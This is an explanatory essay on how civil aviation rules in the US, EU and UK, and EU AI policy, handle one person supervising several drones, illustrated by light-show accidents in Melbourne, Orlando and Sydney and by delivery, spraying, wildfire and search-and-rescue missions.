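Civil aviation law also governs how many aircraft one person may supervise. The military definitions depend on who decides to use force, whereas civil rules establish who is responsible for a safe flight. If a drone photographing a wheat field strays into a helicopter's path, for example, somebody has to answer for it, even though the flight involves no decision to use force.

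Civil rules also use the word "operator" differently from the American weapons directive, in which an operator is always a person. The civil operator is often the company that runs the drones, and the person in charge of a flight has another title, such as "remote pilot in command".

### One aircraft per pilot in the United States

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft*, says the remote pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the safe operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. Someone else may handle the controls under certain conditions, but the remote pilot in command remains responsible.

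Section 107.35 limits that responsibility to one aircraft at a time. Under the current wording, published in the government's online eCFR as *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, nobody may handle the flight controls of more than one drone at once, or act as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one. A visual observer helps the pilot by watching the aircraft and the sky around it. Under the FAA guidance, the limit still applies when the flight is automated. A pilot on the loop who watches two drones fly preset routes breaks the rule even if neither ever needs help.

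The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) introduced the present wording. The older version barred a person from "operating" more than one drone. In US aviation law, "operate" can also mean authorising a flight, and a "person" can be a company, so a firm with two pilots and two drones might have seemed to break the rule. The newer phrase, "manipulate flight controls", avoids this problem.

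Section 107.35 limits the number of aircraft per person, whether or not the aircraft coordinate. Ten pilots could each take charge of one drone in what the US Air Force would call a swarm, a group that shares its tasks over a network, without needing an exception. One pilot in charge of two drones would need an exception even if the drones operated independently.

A private company running the river search under Part 107 would therefore need four remote pilots or a waiver. With a single pilot, it would need a second waiver, because Part 107 normally requires drones to stay within sight and these four start up to 45 km apart.

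A waiver applicant must describe the whole operation and show that it can be safe under the waiver's terms. A convincing application for four aircraft would have to explain how they stay apart, how the pilot notices a fault in one, and what the other three do while the pilot deals with it. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application*, which the firm attributes to the FAA, covers a flight of four identical octocopters. The firm warns that the sample addresses the hazards of that one scenario, so an applicant can't simply copy it.

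The firm also says it has obtained "swarming waivers" for drone light shows and crop spraying. Part 107 doesn't use the word "swarm", but in this usage it means any group of drones for which a pilot needs a waiver of section 107.35.

### Part 108 and the flight coordinator

Waivers suit occasional flights better than a delivery service that runs all day, so on 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed general rules for flights beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108. Congress had required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the deadline as 7 December 2026. In early December, the final rule was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July, so Part 107 and its waivers still apply.

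Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final rule will be "very much" what is already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. That makes the proposal a reasonable guide to the final rule, though his remark at an industry event doesn't bind the department.

The proposal has no remote pilot in command. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions instead. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, although both would undergo security checks. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a training company, adds that coordinators would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the specific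 drone model.

This divides the remote pilot's job between the coordinator, who watches and intervenes, and the supervisor, who holds the final authority that Part 107 gives to the pilot. Much of the responsibility also moves from the individual to the company (Nilsson, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, 2025).

The FAA's reason is that automation has already reduced the pilot's role and will reduce it further. Part 108 drones would have a simplified control system and would have to stay stable on their own even when something goes wrong. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) describes the remaining human job as making sure the automation works properly.

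The proposal sets no single limit on aircraft per coordinator. According to Nilsson's summary of section 108.210(b), a company must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Manufacturers would have to state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in the manual for each model, and the FAA would assess plans to fly several drones case by case.

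The words "and emergency" may matter more than the rest of that rule. Suppose a coordinator can comfortably watch 20 delivery drones on a normal day because they rarely need help. Then a storm closes the landing site, and every drone needs a new destination within two minutes. If each decision takes 20 seconds, the coordinator can redirect only six in time. The safe number is six unless software can redirect the others, even though the average workload over a month would suggest 20 or more.

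The proposal sets some fixed limits on the size of a company's fleet. According to Pilot Institute, a company with a permit could have up to 100 active aircraft for parcel delivery, 50 for demonstrations, 25 for surveying and ten for farming. Companies that want more would generally need an operating certificate, which brings closer FAA scrutiny. A delivery company with 100 drones could meet its fleet limit with two coordinators or with twenty, so the limit doesn't determine how many aircraft each person handles.

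The proposed permit for "civic interest" flights allows up to 25 aircraft and requires a government contract, so a company with such a contract could use four aircraft for a river search. One coordinator could direct all four if the manual's ratio allowed it and the FAA approved the plan. The company would also have to record who was assigned to each flight. If aircraft B's engine failed and aircraft A took over its areas, the record would show who was watching A, even though software chose A's new route.

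DroneUp, a drone delivery firm, opposes removing the remote pilot and argues that vague titles such as "flight coordinator" make it less clear who is accountable. At a minimum, it wants the position renamed "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and more thorough training required. The training seems more important than the name. DroneUp's stronger argument is that a pilot certificate gives the FAA a direct check on the individual, while the proposal would let the company decide whether its own coordinators are competent.

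Woolpert's *Part 108*, a blog post by the American surveying and engineering company, describes the change from Part 107 to Part 108 as a move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop". In this commercial usage, a person in the loop flies the aircraft, and a person on the loop watches several aircraft fly themselves. Nobody has to approve anything in either case. The description overstates the change, because a Part 107 pilot who watches one automated drone is already on the loop by this standard. Part 108 would mainly change how many aircraft that person may watch and who is responsible for them.

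### Able to intervene or needed to intervene

Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which sets the EU's operating rules for civil drones, defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which an unmanned aircraft flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. A 2018 EU regulation defines the remote pilot as the person responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. If the aircraft flies automatically, the pilot must monitor its course and remain able to change it at any time. This is nearly the military definition of a human on the loop, except that it concerns the aircraft's course rather than an attack.

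Directive 3000.09 calls a US military weapon system autonomous if it needs no further intervention to select and engage a target, while the EU calls a flight autonomous only if the pilot cannot intervene. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself while a person watches and can call it off is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the directive, but its flight is not autonomous under the EU definition. Readers can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether a person can intervene. The EU rules don't cover military aircraft, so no authority would apply both tests to the same flight.

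| Example | US military test | EU civil test |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks by itself while an operator can stop it | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Missile that homes in on a truck its crew chose, with no recall | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone without a link that chooses its own target | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone that strikes only on command and that an operator can redirect | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |

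The first two examples get opposite answers. The EU test is closer to China's 2018 proposal in Geneva, which covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started.

Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a flight doesn't count as autonomous just because the pilot can't intervene while the radio link is down or an emergency procedure is under way. Similarly, the American label "operator-supervised" still applies during jamming.

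EASA's public advice also makes the definition less clear. It describes an autonomous drone as one that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention, even in unforeseen situations, which is closer to the American test of whether the machine needs help. A drone could meet that description even if its pilot could still take over, but its flight would then not be autonomous under the regulation. The regulation is the binding text, so its definition should prevail.

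The EU's "open" category allows low-risk flights without prior authorisation, but it excludes autonomous operations. A company that wants to fly without a pilot who can intervene therefore needs at least an authorisation in the "specific" category, which normally requires it to assess the risks and show how it will reduce them.

A pilot who wants to supervise several drones also faces closer scrutiny. EASA publishes ready-made risk assessments for some common types of flight, but these generally assume that the remote pilot handles one aircraft at a time. A company that plans to use one pilot for the river search would therefore have to make its own safety case, much like an American applicant for a waiver. It could still be confident that its search was not "autonomous" as long as the pilot could redirect each aircraft.

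Britain kept the EU regulation in domestic law after Brexit and has since amended parts of it, but the definition of an autonomous operation still depends on whether the pilot can intervene. The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance comes close to an official civil definition of a swarm, using the term for several aircraft controlled collectively instead of one by one. The authority requires an authorisation for such flights.

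Like Brigadier Sheldon's description of robots that people command as a group, the civil wording emphasises how people direct the aircraft. But it doesn't require the aircraft to communicate or adapt, so a light show in which each drone follows a stored path qualifies, as it does under the American audit office's definition. This makes sense for a safety regulator, because one mistaken command can bring down fifty drones whether or not they communicate with each other.

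### m people and N aircraft

Aviation researchers write "m:N" when *m* people are in charge of *N* aircraft. A conventional drone flight is 1:1, and one pilot with four drones is 1:4. When *m* is greater than one, the people usually share the fleet instead of each keeping a fixed set of aircraft, so 4:40 can differ from four separate 1:10 groups.

Coordinators can shorten delays considerably by sharing requests. Suppose each of 40 aircraft needs help at random times, about once every 20 minutes. A request takes a minute on average, but some are much shorter and some much longer. If each of four coordinators has ten aircraft, one may have a queue while another has nothing to do. If all four can answer any request, a queue forms only when all of them are busy.

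The benefit depends on how quickly a coordinator can understand an unfamiliar aircraft's situation. The last row of the table assumes this takes an extra 30 seconds per request.

| Arrangement | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Average time until solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coordinators with ten aircraft each | 50% | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Four coordinators sharing 40 aircraft | 17% | 5 seconds | 65 seconds |
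| The same, with 30 seconds to catch up | 51% | 46 seconds | 136 seconds |

All three arrangements have ten aircraft per person, yet the average time to solve a problem varies by a factor of two. In the last arrangement, the coordinators are also busy 75 per cent of the time, above the 70 per cent at which Cummings and Mitchell's sources found that performance declined. A well-designed display that cuts the catch-up time from 30 seconds to five could therefore help more than an extra coordinator.

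NASA has studied m:N operations, in which m pilots share N aircraft, with industry because delivery drones and air taxis would be expensive to run with a pilot for each one. That work hasn't produced a ratio that suits every operation, and regulators haven't adopted one. The proposed Part 108 would leave the ratio to the manufacturer's manual and the FAA's review of each plan. This is sensible because workload depends heavily on the task, but it makes different companies' ratios hard to compare. A manual could give a high ratio of aircraft to pilots for a drone that rarely needs help in good weather, and the FAA would have to judge whether that ratio was still appropriate in a storm.

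A shared fleet also complicates responsibility. Under Part 107, each aircraft needs an identifiable remote pilot in command, so four pilots can't simply share responsibility for 40 drones. Even with a waiver, somebody has to know which pilot is responsible for each aircraft at every moment, including during a handover. If one coordinator thinks she has handed over a drone and her colleague hasn't noticed, nobody is watching it. Part 108 would make the operations supervisor responsible for the whole fleet, which would settle who is accountable for an accident but wouldn't ensure that someone is watching each drone during a handover.

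### The loop phrases in European AI policy

The loop phrases have also spread to AI systems outside aviation and the military, such as software that sorts job applications. An important step was the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines list "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" as ways to oversee an AI system, but the first two don't have their military meanings.

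| Phrase | Military meaning | Meaning in the 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system can't act until a person approves | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| On the loop | The system acts while a person watches and can stop it | People can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation |
| In command | Not one of the loop phrases | People oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide when and how to use it |

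A person who has 30 seconds to veto each of a drone's attacks before it happens is on the loop in military terms but could count as "in the loop" under the European wording.

The change to "on the loop" is larger, because the definition in the guidelines doesn't clearly require that a person be able to stop the system. Software that rejects loan applications could meet the definition if engineers tested it carefully and reviewed its results every month, even if nobody could halt a particular rejection. A weapon supervised this way would be close to "out of the loop".

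"Human-in-command" is closer to the argument, made by Israel and others in Geneva, that people can exercise control before a weapon is in use. It includes the choice not to use a system at all and can also include the power to override the system's decisions, so it overlaps with what soldiers call being on the loop.

The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI describes the choices more plainly than the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", which leave unclear when a person can act. A person might have to approve a decision before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or watch the system and stop it in real time. Designers might also build in limits, such as making a driverless car stop in poor visibility.

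The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also does without the phrases. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, although the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in December 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
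- remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

This list covers most of what a supervisor on the loop needs, including knowledge and the means to stop the system. It sets no minimum time in which to act, so a display that gave the supervisor two seconds to override the system might comply unless a regulator decided that nobody could use the override effectively. The organisation that uses the system must also choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

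In one case, the Act goes further and requires something like the military's human in the loop. If a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately checked it. EU or national law can waive the second check in areas such as policing and border control if it would be disproportionate.

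The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, so Article 14 doesn't apply to a swarm built only for military use. Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to most civil drones that fall under the EU's aviation safety law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for those drones. Until it does, the supervisor of a civil swarm in Europe mainly has to satisfy aviation law. That law requires the remote pilot to be able to change each aircraft's course unless the authorities have approved an autonomous operation.

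## Swarms and supervisors in commercial and civilian missions

The largest groups of drones ever flown have performed in light shows. On 3 February 2026, the Chinese company EHang Egret flew 22,580 drones from one computer in Hefei, a record that DroneXL (2026) distinguishes from larger totals elsewhere in China. On 20 May, three Chinese firms flew 33,615 in Chengdu. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* credits them with "distributed control" of a single swarm. The term could mean that the drones made decisions among themselves, or only that several computers each controlled part of the fleet.

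Delivery, crop spraying, firefighting and search and rescue involve far fewer aircraft, but those aircraft may have much more to decide.

### Light shows

A show designer draws the formations on a computer, and software works out a separate path for each drone that avoids the others. According to Skybrush, which makes show software, each drone stores its own path and follows it in time with the clock signal from navigation satellites. The drones don't communicate with each other, and nobody steers them by radio. Enloe's description of a central system that micromanages every drone "down to the inch" therefore fits the planning better than the flight itself.

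The crew of a drone light show launches the whole group with one command, and so tasks it as one unit. But the drones don't make decisions together, however many there are, and if one fails, the others don't fill the gap in the picture. Such a show is a swarm under the definitions used by the US Government Accountability Office and the UK Civil Aviation Authority, but not under Scharre's.

Popular accounts often blur this difference. Becher's *What Is a Drone Swarm?* defines a swarm as drones that communicate and decide collectively, then cites a light show of 10,197 drones as an example. An older article from Air University, a US Air Force institution, describes an EHang show in which any drone that couldn't reach its position landed by itself. The article treats this as EHang's boast that its swarms could decide how to repair themselves. But landing a drone only removes it from the show,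 and repairing the formation would require another drone to take its place.

A drone show takes more than one person to run, though the crew is small for the number of aircraft. For a show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023, the company had a remote pilot in command, a copilot and five support staff, who set out the drones and then watched for people entering the exclusion zone. The show went badly wrong, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed it almost second by second in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*.

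The pilot gave the launch command at 18:30:15. About 25 seconds later, 45 drones were out of position, and another 78 went out of position over the next half-minute. At 18:31:11, the group automatically set off towards the show area over the harbour. The pilot ordered the drones to hold position at 18:31:43 but hadn't selected any aircraft, so the order had no effect. A second order, five seconds later, reached all the drones that were still connected. By 18:32:50, the control station had lost contact with almost 400, and 427 ended up in the water.

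The wind had exceeded the drones' limit of 8 metres a second shortly after launch and was more than twice that over the harbour. The control station displayed the wind speed at the drones, but the pilot didn't know this, and the software gave no warning. The pilot was on the loop and had a stop order that worked for about the first minute, but didn't know enough to use it in time.

Stopping a show can also be dangerous. These drones flew about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to avoid each other, so ordering them all to return to the launch site would probably have caused many collisions. In Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, another pilot faced this problem with an audience nearby. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the 500 drones the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly and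 some collided. The pilot decided that letting the rest finish was safer than pausing them, and they landed without further trouble.

At a drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports from the NTSB's final findings that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. The whole show was 59 feet (18 metres) out of place, which brought it closer to the spectators, and the pilot hadn't updated the virtual boundary that should have kept the drones away from them. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) adds that investigators also blamed poor oversight.

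The important decision came before take-off. The pilot later told investigators that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have prevented the accident. The later decision to let the show continue may well have been right.

A more recent failure, at the 2026 Vivid Sydney festival, began with a radio problem. NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay* described a plan for 1,000 drones to perform 22 shows over 11 nights. During a show on 25 May, 89 of them came down. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk, with no injuries.

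The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", according to Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*. It said the drones had landed automatically because they could no longer determine their positions accurately enough, and that none had left the safety boundary. If none had, the boundary included at least part of the boardwalk. Skymagic's explanation is provisional because the ATSB (2026) opened an investigation that it expected to finish in the last quarter of the year.

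Radio interference can still cause problems in outdoor shows that rely on position corrections by radio, so Skybrush's claim that stored flight paths eliminate such problems is too strong, at least for these shows. Satellite navigation alone can be off by several metres, and the corrections reduce the error to centimetres. A drone that loses the corrections still has its stored path, but an error of two metres is enough to put it where its neighbour should be.

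### Parcel delivery and crop spraying

A delivery company could have a large fleet and few supervisors without having a swarm. One flight coordinator under the FAA's proposed Part 108 might watch 20 drones, each carrying its own parcel along its own route. If one turned back, its customer would wait and the other drones would carry on.

The drones would still have to avoid each other. The FAA's proposal relies on outside data services that compare planned flights and remove conflicts before take-off, even between rival companies. These services coordinate the flights, but the companies have no common objective and nobody gives their drones a joint task. A fleet becomes more like a centrally planned swarm if its software treats the day's parcels as one pool and reassigns them between drones when something fails.

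On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Local police said the drones had been flying one behind the other. If the first had been able to warn the second of the collision, the second might have turned away, as drones should in a swarm that shares information about its losses. A supervisor could also have intervened, but only by noticing the crash and working out that the next drone was on a similar route.

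The number of drones also determines whether a supervisor can approve each delivery. Suppose each drone drops a parcel every ten minutes and the coordinator needs ten seconds to check that the ground is clear. Twenty drones make 120 drops an hour and keep the coordinator busy for a third of the time. With sixty drones, the checks would take the entire hour. The company would have to hire more people, let software make the check, or put the coordinator on the loop and accept that some drops will go ahead unseen.

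Crop spraying uses much smaller groups. Becher reports that in October 2024 the American company Hylio received the FAA's first waiver to fly heavy agricultural drones as a swarm, with up to three drones controlled from one ground station. Each drone can carry 13 gallons, which would weigh about 108 pounds if filled with water. Part 107 limits an entire drone to roughly half that weight, so the permission can't simply have been a waiver of that rule's limit of one aircraft per pilot.

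Hylio's drones can reportedly spray up to 70 acres an hour, though Becher doesn't make clear whether that is for one drone or three. Either way, much of the work is on the ground. If a field needs two gallons an acre, 70 acres take 140 gallons, or nearly 11 full tanks, so somebody would have to refill a drone about every five and a half minutes. If each of three drones covered 70 acres an hour, refills would be less than two minutes apart. A farm that wants to save labour might gain more from an automatic filling station than from a fourth drone.

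It is also unclear whether Hylio's group is a swarm in the military sense. "Linked" could mean that the drones divide a field among themselves and take over each other's strips, or that each drone sprays a strip the pilot assigned beforehand. Preassigned strips are probably good enough for a small field, because a pilot can reassign two or three by hand.

### Wildfires and search and rescue

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science have designed a drone swarm to fight wildfires, which move and soon make a fixed plan out of date. According to Becher, the drones locate a fire, estimate its size and spread, and decide without a central controller how many should put it out while the rest keep searching for other fires. Becher gives no number of aircraft and no results from a real fire, so Becher's account is better evidence of how researchers want to divide the work than of whether drones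 can put out forest fires.

A fire grows measurably while drones wait for a supervisor to approve a water drop. Suppose a fire spreads outwards in a circle whose radius grows by three metres a minute, so its edge lengthens by about 19 metres every minute. If the supervisor takes two minutes to approve the first drop, the edge grows by about 38 metres, and the drones need about four extra loads of water if each load covers ten metres. The delay is usually worthwhile because it lets the supervisor check that nobody is underneath. Away from people, though, the supervisor could reasonably approve a whole area in advance.

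Search and rescue comes closest to the military idea of a swarm. Becher describes ten palm-sized drones from Zhejiang University in China that flew through dense forest without central control. They detected obstacles with depth cameras, shared information and coordinated their movements. The researchers published this work in 2022 and had disaster relief and conservation in mind. In a rescue, the drones would also have to recognise a person under the trees and alert somebody who can help.

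The earlier river search also has a task and a supervisor. It meets every part of the US Air Force's definition, including the requirement for an operator on or in the loop, although it involves no weapons or opponent.

### The five missions compared

Accident investigators have examined light shows in detail. Becher describes how some of the other groups coordinate, but not who supervises them. For everything except the light show, the last three rows of the table therefore give the arrangement a careful operator would choose, not a reported one.

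| | Light show | Parcel delivery | Crop spraying | Wildfire | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Melbourne, 2023 | US proposal, 2025 | Hylio, from 2024 | Indian Institute of Science design | Zhejiang University trial |
| Aircraft | 500 | Up to 100 per permit | Up to three | Not stated | Ten |
| Staff | Two pilots and five support crew | Depends on the drone model and the FAA's review | One ground station, crew not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
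| Result | 427 drones lost | None yet, as the rule isn't final | Up to 70 acres an hour | No field result stated | Flight through dense forest |
| Coordination | Central plan stored on each drone | Separate routes, kept apart in advance | Unclear | Among the drones | Among the drones |
| Tasked as one unit? | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| What needs approval? | Launch | Launch, and each drop near people | The field boundary and the start of spraying | Each drop, or an area for drops | Sending rescuers, and closing an area |
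| What can the supervisor stop? | Chosen drones or the whole group | Any flight or drop | The spray, then the flight | Drops, without ending the search | One aircraft or the whole search |
| Lost link | Some held, some returned, some landed | Return, or land at a planned site | Stop spraying and return | Keep searching but drop nothing | Finish the assigned areas and return |

The number of aircraft barely helps predict the other answers, since the largest group makes no shared decisions and the ten forest drones make many. The supervisor's position also changes within a single mission. A show pilot is in the loop at launch because the aircraft need the pilot's command to take off. After that, the pilot is on the loop because the show continues unless the pilot stops it.

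### What carries over from defence

Task-level command carries over easily to commercial and civilian missions. One order launches a show, and one order could start a river search. The difficulty is again in selecting the right members of the group. The Melbourne pilot lost five seconds because the software wouldn't accept a general order to hold until the pilot had selected the aircraft. Those five seconds would probably not have saved the show, but a supervisor in an emergency shouldn't have to select aircraft before giving an order meant for all of them. Skybrush's *Feature highlights* lists buttons that make the whole fleet land, return or cut its motors.

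Skybrush also gives the crew three independent links for such orders. Two of them are one-way, so a crew relying on them gets no acknowledgement and has to watch the drones to see whether they obey. This is less of a problem at a show, where the drones are overhead, than in a search, where they may be out of sight behind a hill.

Displays for the whole group also carry over. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Drone Swarms*, three specialists at the American company Charles River Analytics argue that the supervisor needs to understand the swarm's assignment, progress and health without being responsible for each vehicle's activity. The Melbourne control station was much better at monitoring the health of single drones than of the whole swarm. It distinguished six types of error, and if a drone was merely out of position, the pilot had to intervene only if the distance kept growing.

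That rule is sensible for one drone, but when a hundred drift at once, they probably have a common cause that can't be fixed by attending to each aircraft separately. Nine per cent of the Melbourne drones were out of position about 25 seconds after the launch command, and about a quarter were by the time the group set off over the water. A display that showed only that percentage might have helped the pilot more than hundreds of separate warnings did. The software could also have held the group over the launch site automatically once the share passed, say, five per cent. The company has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue.

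Planning for a lost link matters as much in civilian missions as in defence, but the best response can differ. Returning home is the cautious choice for a single aircraft but may be the most dangerous one for 500 drones without collision sensors. Landing on the spot is reasonable over an empty field, but not over a harbour, where the drones would end up in the water. Divers recovered 236 of the drones lost in Melbourne.

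### What does not carry over

None of these missions involves a decision to attack, so there is no target selection in the military sense. Some still depend on recognition. A firefighting swarm has to distinguish a wildfire from a campfire or a farmer's controlled burn, and a search swarm has to tell a person from a warm rock. Software that gets this wrong can send the whole group to the wrong place, as it can in a weapon, but the harm is usually smaller and slower, so there is more time to correct it.

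Civil crews also rarely face an opponent who jams their radios and learns from the result, but they do face interference. At a 70-drone show in Dortmund in September 2024, jamming or false satellite signals disrupted the drones' navigation shortly after take-off, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Drotek Io Star, Saturday 21 September 2024*. The control system shut off the motors, and several drones were badly damaged. In Melbourne, the ATSB ruled out false signals by comparing the drones' reported positions with security-camera footage. In Sydney, Skymagic saw no early sign of foul play, according to Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound*.

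A civil crew therefore needs a plan for bad signals but can usually assume that nobody will exploit it, which makes simple responses safer. For example, if a rescue service's swarm goes home when its link fails, the service loses only some search time.

Civilian missions also need little secrecy, which is an advantage. Shortly before the Melbourne launch, the copilot announced the show to nearby pilots on the aviation radio band. A search team can also give a helicopter crew the areas, heights and lost-link routes of all its drones. An army that published the same information would show the enemy where to find its drones. Civil accidents also lead to public investigations, so one company can learn from another's mistakes, though the reports can be slow. The ATSB published its findings on Melbourne in 2025, about two years after the show and too late to help the Orlando crew.

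### Decisions in place of the use of force

Each civil mission still includes an irreversible action. In delivery, spraying and firefighting, that action is releasing the load. For example, pesticide that lands on a neighbour's vegetables can't be recovered, whereas a drone that takes a wrong turn can turn back.

In spraying, the most important thing to approve is therefore the field boundary. If a crew misplaced a field by 18 metres, as the Orlando crew misplaced their show, the drones would overshoot one edge by that distance. Along a 400-metre edge, they would spray about 1.8 acres of somebody else's land, which would take a minute and a half at 70 acres an hour. A supervisor who approved every pass using the same wrong map would not prevent this, so a second person should check the map against the field.

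For a light show, the corresponding decision is how close to fly the drones to people. The Uvify drones in Orlando weighed about a kilogram each, and the one that struck the boy was moving at about 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour. It had roughly the energy of a one-kilogram weight dropped from 20 metres. The choices that allowed the collision concerned the show's position and boundary, and were made before takeoff. The pilot did not decide to hurt anybody, or receive a prompt to approve hitting a spectator.

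In search and rescue, the obvious use for a person in the loop is to confirm reports that the drones have found somebody. Suppose that a swarm takes 10,000 pictures, five of which contain a person. The software detects four of the five and also raises a false alarm on one in every 200 pictures without a person. The supervisor receives 54 alerts, of which 50 are wrong. Checking them for 15 seconds each takes less than 14 minutes, whereas checking all the pictures would take nearly 42 hours. It also saves the rescue teams 50 wasted journeys.

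If a swarm misses one person in five on each pass over an area, the supervisor never receives the pictures those people are in. Declaring the area clear is therefore a more serious decision than judging the pictures that do arrive, because nobody may go back there. Two passes would miss one person in 25 if the misses were independent, but in practice someone under a roof is likely to be invisible both times. A swarm can reasonably choose its own routes and repeat its own searches, but a person who knows the limits of its cameras should decide when to stop looking.

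### Air-safety duties and liability

Being on the loop may be less demanding in civil use because nobody has to judge whether a target is lawful. A military supervisor may have to decide within seconds whether a truck is carrying soldiers or civilians. Civil operators can also choose when to fly, so they can wait until the next day if the wind is too strong for a show or the map of a field looks wrong.

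This freedom is limited in practice. In the half-hour before the Melbourne launch, the pilot was answering messages from a client asking whether the show would go ahead, while working with a colleague to move the show away from a boat's mast. The move put the top of the show above the height that the regulator had approved, but the pilot went ahead anyway. The ATSB concluded that a high workload had affected the pilot's decisions and that the pilot was probably under pressure to perform.

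The duty to fly safely also lasts from take-off to landing, even when software does all the flying, whereas the decision to attack is only one part of a military mission. A supervisor whose last 300 flights went well, about as much experience as the Orlando pilot had, neglects that duty if this record leads them to look away for two minutes, even if nothing happens.

Civilian emergencies can be as short as military ones. The drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide what to do about the Tornado. Civilian crews can also tolerate fewer losses. A military commander might well send out a swarm expecting to lose a tenth of it, but Vivid Sydney replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks after losing about nine per cent of its planned fleet in one evening, even though nobody was injured.

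The difficulty of supervising a group of drones depends largely on whether they can stop safely. Sprayers can close their valves, and search drones over open country can usually hold position or fly home, so supervising them is easy by military standards. When drones in a show are colliding near a crowd, the pilot may have no safe option, because holding, landing, returning and continuing can all bring a drone down on somebody. The power to intervene is worth very little to that pilot without good preparation, so regulators would be wise to give preflight checklists more weight than the ability to stop the drones during a show.

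Liability also makes the civil supervisor's position more exposed. The boy's mother sued Sky Elements, the company that flew the Orlando show, and the City of Orlando. American law generally shields the government from lawsuits over combat in wartime, but a company that flies drones over a public park has no such protection. According to FOX 35, the parties have proposed a confidential settlement, which a judge must still approve. If the judge does, no court will have ruled on how to divide the blame among the pilot, the company and the city that hired it.

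Sky Elements has accepted the NTSB's findings and now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists and independent checks of the settings. The operator of the Melbourne show also decided to use two approved pilots every time. After their accidents, both companies added people and checks around the person supervising the drones rather than reducing the number of drones, so a single launch command saves less labour than the ratio of drones to pilots implies.
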